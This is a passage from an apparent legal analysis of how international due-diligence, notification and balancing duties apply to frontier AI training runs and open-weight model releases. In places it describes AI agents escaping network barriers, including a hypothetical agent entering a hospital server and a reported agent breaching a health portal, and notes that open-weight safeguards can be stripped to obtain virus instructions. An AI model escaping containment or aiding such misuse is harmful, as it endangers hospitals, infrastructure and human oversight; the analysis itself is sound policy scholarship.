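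Of these duties, the duty to warn of an emergency has the best legal support when applied to AI. The Corfu Channel case concerned ships and sailors, so an affected state can rely on it without first showing that AI falls under environmental law. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments also agreed a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, but it supports a duty to warn about AI only by analogy.

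### A training run, month by month

Suppose an American developer wants to train a model to find and repair flaws in computer networks. The training run is due to start in September 2027 and last five months. This example assumes that the United States follows the Prevention Articles in full, which is more than customary international law clearly requires.

In January, officials ask how large the training run will be, whether the model will use tools on live networks, and what the previous model could do. That model broke into a fifth of its practice systems, and the new one will train with ten times as much computing power. The officials conclude that there is a risk of significant harm abroad.

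In February, the developer drafts a full assessment and government specialists check it. It covers the barriers around the agents, the means to shut them down, the security of the model's parameters, and the foreign systems that an escaped agent could reach. It also includes forecasts of what the model will be able to do at each stage, with estimates of their uncertainty.

In March, the United States notifies Ireland, where the developer rents a second data centre, and Kenya, whose hospitals use software that the previous model broke into during tests. The notice leaves out the training method but describes the danger and the precautions, includes the assessment, and names an official whom the two governments can call at any hour.

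**May.** Kenya objects and asks for the whole run to take place offline. The United States agrees to have outside experts attack the barriers first, but says the model cannot learn its task without some network access. The two governments fail to agree. Kenya has no veto, so the United States may authorise the run once it has Kenya's reply and either Ireland's reply or the end of the six-month period. It must still take Kenya's interests into account, and the consultations have to be a genuine attempt to find a solution. (How to balance the two countries' interests is a separate problem.)

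In June, Brazil learns of the plan from the news, having received no notice. Under Article 11 of the International Law Commission's text, it can ask the United States for notification, giving documented reasons for thinking itself at risk. If the United States refuses, it must also give documented reasons, and Brazil can then insist on consultations. During these, Brazil can ask for feasible precautions and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension. Chile had no comparable procedure when it asked Bolivia about projects it had read about in the press.

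**September to November.** The run starts. In November, a scheduled test shows that the model can discover unknown flaws and combine them into an intrusion without help. The February assessment had forecast this ability for the end of the run at the earliest, if at all. The developer disconnects the agents from the network, specialists repeat the assessment, and the United States sends the results to the three governments under Article 12.

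If a model's abilities jump unexpectedly during a training run, the case law of the International Court of Justice supports a new assessment, because the Court has called the duty to assess continuous. Nicaragua promised the Court a new study before any substantial expansion of its dredging of the San Juan River, and a jump in abilities can change the risk as much as such an expansion would. Waiting another six months for other states to respond would be hard in the middle of a run, but six months is the maximum under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on prevention, so the governments could agree on a shorter period, such as a week.

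In December, after the agents go back online, one gets past a filter and enters a hospital server in Portugal, a country nobody had thought to notify. The United States must now warn Portugal by the fastest means available, without waiting for the developer to finish its investigation.

**February 2028.** The run ends. The assessment covered training, so officials need a new one before the developer sells access to the finished model.

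### Abilities that nobody predicted

Before training a model, a developer can forecast roughly how well it will perform overall, but not every ability it will acquire. A host state could argue that it cannot assess dangers that don't exist yet, and that an assessment at this stage would be little more than guesswork.

The Court did not accept Costa Rica's later studies of its road, which failed to evaluate the risk of future harm. A government that waited until a model was finished before testing it would be in a similar position. A government does not need an exact forecast to take precautions, because it can already tell which barriers to check from the previous model's results and the new model's access to tools.

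Assessments at milestones would fill most of the gap. Officials could require one before training starts, others during training, and more before the developer connects the model to a network, uses it internally or releases it. If a 150-day run uses computing power at a steady rate, and the developer tests the model after one eighth, one quarter and one half of the computation, the tests fall on about days 19, 38 and 75. Nobody would test the model again until day 150. A sensible schedule would add checks at fixed intervals, and an extra one whenever the model passed a danger threshold.

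Assessing every training run separately could also overwhelm a regulator. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that states may assess emissions through general procedures that cover many activities, but it still wanted individual assessments for particularly significant projects. A government could likewise set common requirements for ordinary training runs and examine the most dangerous ones individually.

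### When every state could be affected

On a literal reading of Article 8, the United States might have to notify nearly every country in the world, because it cannot know where an escaped AI agent would go. Uruguay, by contrast, knew that pollution from its pulp mills would reach Argentina.

The law student Advitiya Pathak argues in *Beyond Bilateral Notification and Consultation* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the climate opinion has moved the law beyond notice between neighbouring states. The Court wrote that consultation is particularly warranted when an activity significantly affects collective efforts to protect the climate. Pathak concludes that states owe this consultation to the international community as a whole, and that both single projects and policies, such as a round of drilling licences, can trigger the duty. If the same reasoning applied to AI, a government might have to consult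 other states before repealing its safety rules.

That would be a large step. Pathak acknowledges that the scholar Voigt reads the passage more conservatively, as a factor to consider for individual projects. The Court's reasoning also depends on a climate that all states share and a temperature goal they have agreed to pursue, and states have no comparable goal for AI. The Court said only that due diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, where this is necessary to choose the right precautions. Consulting 190 governments on how to isolate an AI agent would probably not help a state choose better precautions.

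Notice through an international body would be more practical. The state of origin could file one notice, which the body would pass on to every government. The state could then send more detail to countries that are particularly exposed. Similar arrangements already exist. Uruguay had to give notice through a joint river commission, and Costa Rica notified the secretariat of the international wetlands convention about a stretch of its road. For AI, governments would first have to choose a body and give it technical staff. They would also need to agree on what a notice must contain, because customary law does not specify it.

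### Secrets and rivals

A full notice could reveal how a company trains its models or what a military version might do. Under Article 14, a state may withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can.

This exception should still allow a useful notice. Kenya needs to know what kind of attack to prepare for, what an attack would look like, and whom to call, but it does not need the model's parameters or details of how it was trained. The case is harder when the secret information is itself dangerous, for example if the developer has found a weakness in its own barriers. Publishing the details could help an attacker, but other governments could not judge the risk without them. Inspectors from a neutral body could examine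 the evidence in confidence and report only their conclusions.

A rival might also respond to a notice by speeding up its own work. If the United States told China that a much stronger model was coming in six months, Chinese developers would have that long to respond. President Trump said in September that the United States was far ahead of China in AI and would therefore not share its advances, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

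The need for secrecy is a serious objection to a six-month notice that describes a model's expected abilities. The objection has less force if the notice covers only the danger and the precautions, or if rivals exchange notices at the same time. The case for secrecy is weakest after an accident. A report that an agent has escaped may reveal something about its abilities, but the country it has attacked may discover them anyway.

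### Testing by government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute already does part of what an impact assessment would do. It tested Astra before release, so the British government learned in advance about the dangers of a model that people in Britain might use or be harmed by. In that respect, the test also resembled notice to an affected state.

But the institute tests by agreement with the company, and Kenya has no right to the results. The test also did not amount to notice from the United States, and under Pulp Mills a company cannot give notice in its government's place. A host state could meet this objection by adopting an institute's findings as its own assessment and sending them to the states at risk.

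### The US–China incident channel

The arrangement closest to an emergency notice is the channel that the United States and China announced in late September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The White House described it as a bilateral channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, the president's preferred term. China's State Council called them "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

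VietNamNet notes that neither the United States nor China explained what would count as an incident, how their alert channel would work or which agency would run it. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November and also planned to exchange good practice on testing advanced models.

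Experts who spoke to VOA differed on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an agent's unauthorised access to a website or other online resource in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce more false alarms, but it would give the other country time to act before anyone knew how bad the damage was.

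Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise Washington could tell Beijing about an incident only if a developer chose to report it. The channel is also bilateral and deals with incidents, so it does not warn other countries or require notice before a risky run. It would not have helped Australia, for example, whose government said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its health data portals.

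### Whether any state thinks the law requires this

No government appears to have said that international law requires it to assess whether a frontier model could cause harm abroad, or to notify other states of a training run. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the U.S. and Chinese governments as saying that they agreed to create a channel, and neither mentions an existing duty in the quoted wording.

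These practices therefore do not yet amount to a custom specific to AI, and an affected state would have to rely on the general duties. But if the United States can warn China within hours that an agent has escaped, it could hardly claim to be unable to warn Kenya.

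## Weighing a state's right to develop AI against others' exposure

Kenya wanted the entire imagined training run to take place offline, and the United States refused. Neither government was being unreasonable. A state is generally free to permit lawful activities in its own territory, but that freedom "is not unlimited", according to the preamble to the Prevention Articles. The two governments need some way to weigh the American interest in the model against the danger to Kenya.

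### The lake in the Pyrenees

The main authority for denying neighbours a veto is the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), which lawyers usually call Lac Lanoux. The lake is in France and drains into the River Carol, which flows into Spain. The power company Électricité de France wanted to dam the lake, divert its water towards the Atlantic to generate electricity, and return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel before the border. According to a note in an extract from the award, the diversion would take a quarter of the river's flow, and 18,000 Spanish farmers used the river.

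Spain argued that France needed its consent under an 1866 treaty and under general international law. The arbitrators found no such rule in the treaty, in custom or in general principles of law. They reasoned that requiring consent would give Spain a "right of veto" over what France did in its own territory, and they would accept such a serious restriction only on clear and convincing evidence.

France still had to negotiate in good faith. It could not avoid this by declaring the project harmless, because Spain was the sole judge of its own interests. The arbitrators distinguished Spain's rights, which France had to respect, from its other interests, which France only had to take into account. They found that France had taken those interests into account. France had first offered only compensation, then to return part of the water, and finally to return all of it. In 1956 it also offered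 to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for dry years. Spain rejected any plan that took the water out of its natural course.

In the Lake Lanoux arbitration, Spain feared that France would be able to cut off the water deliberately. The arbitrators replied that technology gives states ever more ways to break their promises, but that a state does not need permission from those it might threaten before acquiring such means. A state that hosts AI developers could defend the building of a powerful model in almost the same words. However, the arbitrators were discussing deliberate wrongdoing, which the law does not presume, whereas an AI agent can escape from a test even when the government acts in good faith.

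The award is also weaker authority for dangerous projects than for safe ones. Spain had not clearly alleged that the works carried an "abnormal risk", and the French plan left Spain with as much water as before. The arbitrators therefore did not have to decide whether France could build a dam that seriously endangered Spanish towns.

### What goes into the balance

The International Law Commission relied on the award when it drafted Article 9 of the Prevention Articles. Under Article 9(2), the states concerned must seek a solution based on "an equitable balance of interests", and Article 10 lists six factors for them to consider. The Commission left the list open and did not rank or weight the factors, because hazardous activities differ so much. Like the other articles, Article 10 binds states only to the extent that it reflects customary international law.

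Suppose the American developer could meet Kenya's demand by training the model on a sealed replica of the networks. This would cost an extra $60 million, delay the run by two months and produce a somewhat weaker model.

The governments would first compare the degree of risk with the means of preventing or repairing the harm. The previous model broke into a fifth of its practice systems, which counts against the run, but outside experts can test the barriers by attacking them before the run starts. Repair is only partly possible, because a hospital can restore its records from backups but patients may die while the records are unavailable. A similar comparison for environmental harm would matter mainly for the data centre's fumes and emissions.

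They would then consider how important the activity is. Article 10 mentions only the activity's advantages for the state of origin, but because its list of factors is not exhaustive, the United States could also point to benefits elsewhere. For example, the model might repair the software that Kenya's hospitals use. That benefit should carry more weight if the developer has promised to share the repairs than if it hopes to sell them.

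The Commission started from the principle that the polluter pays, so the developer or the United States should pay for the replica if the Articles require it as a precaution. If Kenya wanted more protection than the Articles require, it could offer to contribute, and it might then be reasonable to expect the United States to choose the more expensive option. The governments would also ask whether the developer could get the same results elsewhere or by other means. If the replica cost $60 million in a programme worth billions, the United States would struggle to argue that the expense made the run uneconomic. It would have a better argument if the model could not learn its task on a replica.

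Kenya could hardly insist that an American company work offline if it let Kenyan companies train agents on live networks without any checks. The governments should also consider practice in other countries. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, an analysis from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, the two countries agree most strongly that developers should test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. That agreement would support a Kenyan request for testing, but not necessarily a request for a sealed run, since it is about release.

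A fair result might be for the developer to use the replica for most of the run and connect the model to live networks only for the last few weeks, after outside experts have tested the barriers. Two other governments could weigh the same factors differently in good faith.

### Whether balancing can justify harm

The United States might argue that a model worth $10 billion to its economy justifies $200 million of damage in Kenya. Article 10 gives this argument some support, because it weighs the activity's importance against the potential harm. The commentary quotes a 1927 German case about the waters of the Danube, in which the court considered both the injury to one state and its size relative to the other's advantage. The commentary also advises that precautions should not cost so much that the activity is no longer economically viable.

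Under Article 9, the states balance their interests to choose preventive measures. Prevention still comes first under Article 3, and the state of origin may settle for minimising the risk only where full prevention is not possible. If consultations fail, the state may go ahead, but "without prejudice to the rights" of the other states. Balancing is therefore better understood as a way to decide how to manage a risk than as permission to allow preventable harm because an activity is profitable. Nor does poor profitability automatically reduce the care a state owes, so an AI company's bad year would not in itself lower the care the United States owes Kenya.

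Balancing can still leave the affected state with a loss. Suppose one set of barriers costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $2 billion accident from 5% to 1%, reducing the expected damage by $80 million. A second set costs another $400 million and cuts the chance only to 0.9%, reducing the expected damage by another $2 million. A government that required the first set but not the second could probably show due diligence. If the accident happened anyway, Kenya would have suffered serious harm from a risk that the United States had knowingly and lawfully left in place.

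### Whether any benefit can outweigh a catastrophe

This reasoning is much harder to apply when the possible harm is human extinction. Suppose an AI programme would save two million lives through new medicines but carried a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss would be eight million lives, more than the programme would save. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected loss would be 800,000 lives and the calculation would favour the programme. Nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%.

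Under Article 10, it also matters whether the harm could be repaired, and here it could not be. Even much smaller disasters could be too expensive to put right. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, describes harm on a scale that no single victim or business using the model could absorb or insure against. Tran finds that scholars have paid much less attention to compensating AI harm than to preventing it, especially when the harm crosses borders. A host state therefore cannot assume that money will make up for failing to prevent harm.

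The best argument for allowing development is that AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as a pandemic worse than any in history. The people exposed to AI's risks would then face grave danger with or without AI development, and a ban might not protect them. Preventing such a catastrophe could in principle outweigh a small risk of extinction. Ordinary commercial gain could not plausibly do so, because the state of origin would collect most of the profits while exposing everyone else to that risk. Even the pandemic argument fails if developers could obtain the same protection more safely, for instance with a specialised biological model or after another two years of safety research.

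The absence of a veto is hard to defend when the risk is catastrophic. Lac Lanoux allowed France to go ahead after consulting Spain, but France was going to return Spain's water. Consultation alone would do very little for a country exposed to destruction. The better view is that other states still have no general veto over AI development, but if no available precaution can reduce a plausible risk of catastrophe to a tolerable level, the only appropriate measure is to wait. This follows from the rule that more serious harm demands more care, although no court has gone so far.

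### Foster's limit

A court might want a limit it could apply without calculating the value of a whole AI programme. *Due Regard for Future Generations?* (Foster, 2024) suggests that the no-harm rule may at least require states to avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts" on others. Foster developed the idea to protect future generations from climate change.

The phrase comes from cases about the reasonable use of government power. In 2009 the ICJ considered Nicaragua's rules for boats on the San Juan River, where Costa Rica had a treaty right of navigation. It held that Nicaragua could regulate the traffic as long as the negative impact on that right was not manifestly excessive. In 2023 the Court applied a similar test to American measures against Iranian assets, comparing their impact with their purpose, and ruled against the United States. Foster argues that the Court is describing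 how states must use their sovereignty in general, not only their powers under a treaty.

Foster concedes that none of these cases specifically concerns the no-harm rule. Iran and Costa Rica could also rely on treaty rights, while Kenya has no treaty with the United States about training runs. The limit is therefore a proposal with some judicial support rather than established law.

A test of whether a danger is manifestly excessive would be useful in extreme cases. If officials let a developer skip a $2 million check that would have removed most of a serious risk of $5 billion in damage abroad, a court could call the danger manifestly excessive without deciding how much testing was enough. Foster also thinks that showing "due regard" for others may be a duty of result, so a government might have to reach a decision that respected their interests, not just try to.

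The test has two difficulties. First, it compares an impact with the purpose behind it, so a government could defend almost any danger by claiming a grand enough purpose, such as curing cancer. Second, Foster writes about impacts, so an affected state would have to persuade the court that exposure to a serious risk is already an impact. A host state also could not treat her limit as the only one, because damage of $200 million might not be manifestly excessive compared with the benefits of a large AI programme but would still be significant harm.

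### The argument from a race

A host state's strongest justification may be that its rivals are less careful. If the United States slows down, China or another country may take the lead and build the same models with weaker safeguards, which would put third states such as Kenya in greater danger. Since the no-harm rule is meant to reduce danger, the United States could argue that staying ahead is a form of prevention, or at least that due diligence does not require a step that makes everyone less safe.

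The argument is strong against a demand that one country stop all frontier development on its own. A court should not call a measure appropriate if it would probably increase the risk to the state that asked for it. How likely a halt is to do that depends on facts nobody knows well, including how close the rivals are and whether they would slow down too. Each government is also likely to think it is more careful than its rivals.

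The race argument has far less force against ordinary precautions. An American developer with a six-month lead could spend two weeks testing its barriers and keep nearly all of that lead. Good security may even protect the lead, since a rival could close the gap by stealing the model. The race argument therefore cannot excuse a government that let a developer run agents behind untested barriers.

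Another problem is that every competitor can use the argument. If the United States and China could each cite the other's haste as an excuse, neither would owe any care to Kenya, which is not in the race. International law lets a state respond to another's breach with countermeasures, but only against the state responsible. China's carelessness might justify countermeasures against China, but it would not release the United States from its duty to Kenya.

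The United States could instead plead necessity, a defence that excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent danger. In the Danube dam dispute, Hungary claimed a "state of necessity" because of environmental risks, but the ICJ rejected the claim, saying that the danger was vague and that Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The possibility that a rival will one day misuse a stronger model is vague too. The defence also fails if the breach seriously harms an essential interest of the state owed the duty, and keeping hospitals running is surely such an interest.

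Cooperation is the obvious alternative to a race, and Article 4 of the Prevention Articles requires states concerned to cooperate in good faith. A government that says it cannot act alone should therefore be able to show that it has tried to persuade its rivals to act with it. The agreement the GCSP describes suggests that such efforts aren't hopeless. The GCSP analysis also cites a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group to focus international rules on models that are trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations or more and show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Rules this narrow would not affect most commercial competition. But if a rival refused every serious proposal, the case against unilateral restraint would strengthen.

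### Poorer states' need for AI

Strict limits could also hurt the countries they are meant to protect. A clinic with one doctor for thousands of patients may gain more from an AI system that reads X-rays than a hospital full of specialists would. If American rules delay such a system by a year or double its price, some patients in poorer countries who could have been saved will die. Countries that became rich under loose rules would also deny others the same opportunity.

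Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states have a right to development, and standards that suit some countries may impose an "unwarranted economic and social cost" on others, especially developing ones. A poorer country that hosts AI can cite these principles to argue for rules it can afford, but not for having no rules. Neighboring countries have the same right, and their development would suffer if an escaped AI agent shut down their ports.

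The argument is different when a rich host state makes it on behalf of others. The United States may count Kenya's benefits when it balances interests, but it should not decide for Kenya that they are worth the danger. Under Lac Lanoux, the affected state judges its own interests, so the United States would first have to ask Kenya. Kenya might want quick access to a medical model and still object to a risky cyber run. The United States also could not use Kenya's consent to justify exposing Brazil.

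Many limits would not force a choice between safety and development. A government can require strong barriers around agents that attack computer networks without delaying a tool that reads X-rays. Cost is the harder problem. If safety tests cost $10 million, a large American company could easily afford them, but a Kenyan developer with a budget of $20 million could not survive. Exempting the Kenyan company would not protect others if its model were just as dangerous. Richer states could instead pay for shared testing centres. The Commission's commentary describes technology transfer and financial help of this sort as in the common interest of all states.

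## Releasing open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the learned parameters, or weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can download, alter and run them. A clinic that cannot afford an American company's medical model, for example, may be able to run a free one instead. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish many of the strongest open-weight models. If someone misuses such a model, the affected state will want to know whether the developer's government should have intervened before publication, because it can do very little afterwards.

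### What publication changes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, it gives up all of these controls over the copies people download. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, because people can remove the safeguards, share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors.

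In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that removing an open-weight model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. He cites a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese model without its safeguards how to make a dangerous virus and got an answer. The instructions may not work, but the original model was presumably meant to refuse.

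The danger of releasing open-weight models depends on what they can do. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models.

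The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April. A later British and American test suggests that they had not yet matched it. The Decoder reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

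The gap in general ability is similar. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the narrowing AISI found in cyber abilities may not apply to AI as a whole. There is less evidence on biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that frontier models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which indicates what open models may soon be able to do rather than what they can do now.

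### One model and three states

Suppose a company in State A publishes a model in March. In August, someone in State B removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack a port in State C. The port closes for nine days, which costs $90 million. Assume this counts as significant harm.

The company published the model in state A, and the user altered it and attacked the port from state B. These are separate activities, so under the Prevention Articles each state is the state of origin for the activity in its own territory, provided that activity carried a risk of significant harm. State A cannot rely on the principle that territorial jurisdiction prevails over competing claims, because state B never had jurisdiction over the publication.

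If both governments were careless, C could bring a claim against each of them, and how much of the $90 million each would owe depends on causation. But C could not accuse A of helping B break the law. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, reprinted in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006), a state is responsible for aid only if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act, and in the example both the company and the user are private.

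A similar problem arises in private liability. When a local firm builds a faulty product on a foreign open model, Tran considers the local firm's liability relatively clear but the foreign developer's "legally unsettled".

### Whether A's duty ends at release

A will say that its duty ended in March, because it has no control over a copy in B. That is true of the copy, but C is objecting to A's decision to let the company publish. Under Article 14(1) of the same articles, a breach by a completed act occurs when the state performs the act, even if the effects continue. C would therefore have to show what A's officials knew or should have known in March. A could reply that a breach of a duty to prevent harm occurs only when the harm does. That would move the date of the breach to August, but a court would still have to examine what A did in March.

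A may never have made a formal decision, because many countries don't require permission to publish a model, but that is a weak defence. The International Law Commission says in its commentary that states must also take appropriate measures to identify risky activities, and that this duty is continuing. A government that never looked at what its largest developers were about to publish would have trouble showing that it had taken such measures.

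Some duties remain after release. If A learns in June that altered copies can disable port software, it can make the company stop distributing the model, warn other states, and check the next version more carefully. Because A cannot recall the copies already released, the assessment before release has to cover the altered versions that users will be able to make by removing the safeguards and using better tools than exist in March. No court has said this, but an assessment of the unaltered model alone would leave out the main danger.

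### What B must do

B had no chance to test the model before its release. B could try to ban open models, but, as the US agency NTIA pointed out, it would then have to keep its own citizens from downloading models published elsewhere. Due diligence would not normally require B to inspect everyone's downloads.

B can reasonably be expected to outlaw attacks on foreign computers, to have police who can investigate them, and to act when C reports one. If the attacker rents computers from a company in B, B could order the company to end his access. Corfu Channel applies most directly once B knows about the attack.

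A fourth state may be involved, because people usually get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service. MacCarthy argues that an American ban could apply to both. If a Chinese company's model is on an American platform, the United States may have to act once it learns that the model is dangerous, even though the developer is beyond its reach. Removing the model would make new copies harder to find, but it would not stop a criminal who already had a copy.

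### The user's choice

A's best defence is that a stranger in another country chose to commit a crime. The Commission's example of stockpiled weapons makes the same argument, which has some force because the model would have harmed nobody if the user had not attacked the port.

Corfu Channel shows that a deliberate act by unknown people does not always excuse a state. But Albania knew about a particular minefield in its own waters, while A knows only that someone somewhere will probably misuse the model, and the attack came from B's territory.

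The Alabama arbitration is a closer analogy to releasing open-weight models. British officials let the Confederate warship *Alabama* leave Liverpool in 1862, although American diplomats had warned them about it. The ship left unarmed, took on guns in the Azores and attacked American merchant ships. The arbitrators held Britain responsible for failing to use due diligence, even though others armed the ship and used it to fight outside British territory.

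Britain had argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The United States argued for care proportionate to the size of the danger and the strength of the state, and the International Law Commission notes that the tribunal seemed to prefer this definition. Kenya could now cite it against the United States. The case is a limited precedent, however, because a treaty set Britain's duties. The shipyard was also supplying a known customer at war, whereas an open-weight developer supplies everyone and most of its users do nothing wrong.

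The better view is that foreseeable misuse does not break the causal link if the state had a duty to guard against that misuse. The 2007 Genocide judgment concerned a duty to prevent other people's deliberate crimes, and the ICJ said that the extent of this duty depends partly on the state's capacity to influence those people. A has almost no influence over the user in B, but before release it could have influenced what the user was able to download. C would still need to show more than a general possibility of crime. Its case would be good if A's officials had test results in which the model, without its safeguards, broke into port systems, but poor if the model had only helped the attacker write a convincing email.

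### Marginal risk

A can also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without the model from A's company. This argument concerns marginal risk, which is the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. Suppose the annual chance of an attack on ports that causes $2 billion in damage is 4%, and a new model would raise it to 5%. The marginal risk is one percentage point, or $20 million a year in expected damage. If a rival had published an equally capable model the week before, the marginal risk might be close to zero.

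In a statement published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a group of international experts asked researchers to focus on this added danger. This focus fits due diligence well, because a government that blocks a release prevents nothing if the same ability is freely available elsewhere.

How much danger a release adds depends on what it is compared with. A closed model with the same abilities is less useful to a criminal, because its developer can detect him and cut him off. The gap of four to seven months also matters. If someone else would publish an equally capable model four months later, the release adds only four months of danger, but defenders could have used those months to repair their systems.

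Governments could also approve many releases that each add a small risk. If twenty companies each added half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, every release would look harmless, but together they would add ten points. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how, within weeks of another release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A regulator in A should therefore consider the combined risk of the releases it expects from its own developers. It has much less control over what foreign developers publish, so it should include their existing models in the comparison.

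### The case for release

No rule of customary law forbids a company to publish a model, and open models have benefits. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records abroad. Researchers can study the weights directly, and AISI needs such access for some of its safety work. Open models can also be much cheaper. At list prices, one long run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though attackers benefit from the low price too.

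Independence is perhaps the best argument poorer states have for open-weight release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). By 6 July the department had revoked the order, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). A Kenyan clinic that relied on either model would have suddenly lost access to it, while one running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it.

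The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions are currently a greater danger than the security risks of open models. That is a reasonable argument against banning all open models, but it is less convincing for a model that has scored high on tests of dangerous abilities, because its developer cannot correct a mistake after release.

### The case for stricter care beforehand

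The ICJ expects more care where harm is more serious, and a state loses most of its means of prevention once a model is released, so the state should do more checking before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous risk assessment, and finds that developers and governments have no common standard for deciding when to release. Some supporters of open models also want an assessment first. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule, but only after independent evaluators have approved them.

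MacCarthy reports that in August 2026 the United States' voluntary safety review apparently left out open-weight models. Some people defend such an exclusion by arguing that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them. MacCarthy correctly replies that people can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but that does not make the two equally easy to control. A better reply is that the review should test what the model can do without safeguards. If the results are alarming, the developer can leave out some abilities, offer monitored access for several months before publishing the weights, or keep the model closed.

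### Treaties that require consent

C might want a right to refuse the model before A's company publishes it. States have created such rights for some dangerous goods, but they did so by treaty.

| Treaty | Goods | Condition for export |
|---|---|---|
| Basel Convention, 1989 | Hazardous waste | Written consent of the importing state |
| Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | Listed chemicals and pesticides | Compliance with the importing state's recorded decision |
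| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Living modified organisms for release into the environment, such as genetically modified seed | The importing state's agreement before the first shipment |

Genetically modified seed is the best comparison for open-weight models, because plants can spread and multiply after release, and nobody can be sure of recalling them all. But a shipment of seed has a destination, so the exporter knows which government to ask for consent, whereas a published model is available in every country at once. If every government had to consent, any one of them could stop the release, and the Lac Lanoux tribunal rejected such a veto even between two neighbours.

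The treaties also suggest that custom does not require consent, since states would have had little reason to negotiate these procedures if custom already required them. The United States has joined none of the three treaties. China has joined all three, but none covers software. C can therefore ask for an assessment, and for notice if the release poses a risk of significant harm to C, but it cannot insist that the release wait for its consent.

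A government can restrict the export of model weights from its own territory, as China proposed to do on 16 October 2026. China would require a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best on various measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four Chinese models above the size threshold and, as of 20 October, none above the computing threshold. The rules would exempt weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final.

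China's commerce ministry said that criminals or other non-state groups could use the AI technology covered by China's proposed export controls to threaten "the shared security of humanity", according to the Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. That statement would make it hard for China to deny that it knew of the danger. It is not *opinio juris*, because the ministry did not say that international law required the controls, and ChinaTalk thinks several of them mainly protect Chinese intellectual property.

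The draft also may not slow open releases much. In July, President Xi called for both openness and security. Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance them. The ministry has since promised automatic licences for open-source development, so that exports can go ahead once a company has registered them. An automatic licence would prove that officials knew about a release, but not that anyone had assessed its risks.

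## Causation and harm with many contributors

A state owes compensation only for losses that its own breach caused. If someone in State B uses an AI model from State A to close a port in State C, State C might prove that both governments were careless and still recover none of its $90 million in losses.

### Factual and legal cause

The ICJ requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The act must be both a factual and a legal cause of the injury. It is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it, and a legal cause if the link is also close enough to justify making the state pay.

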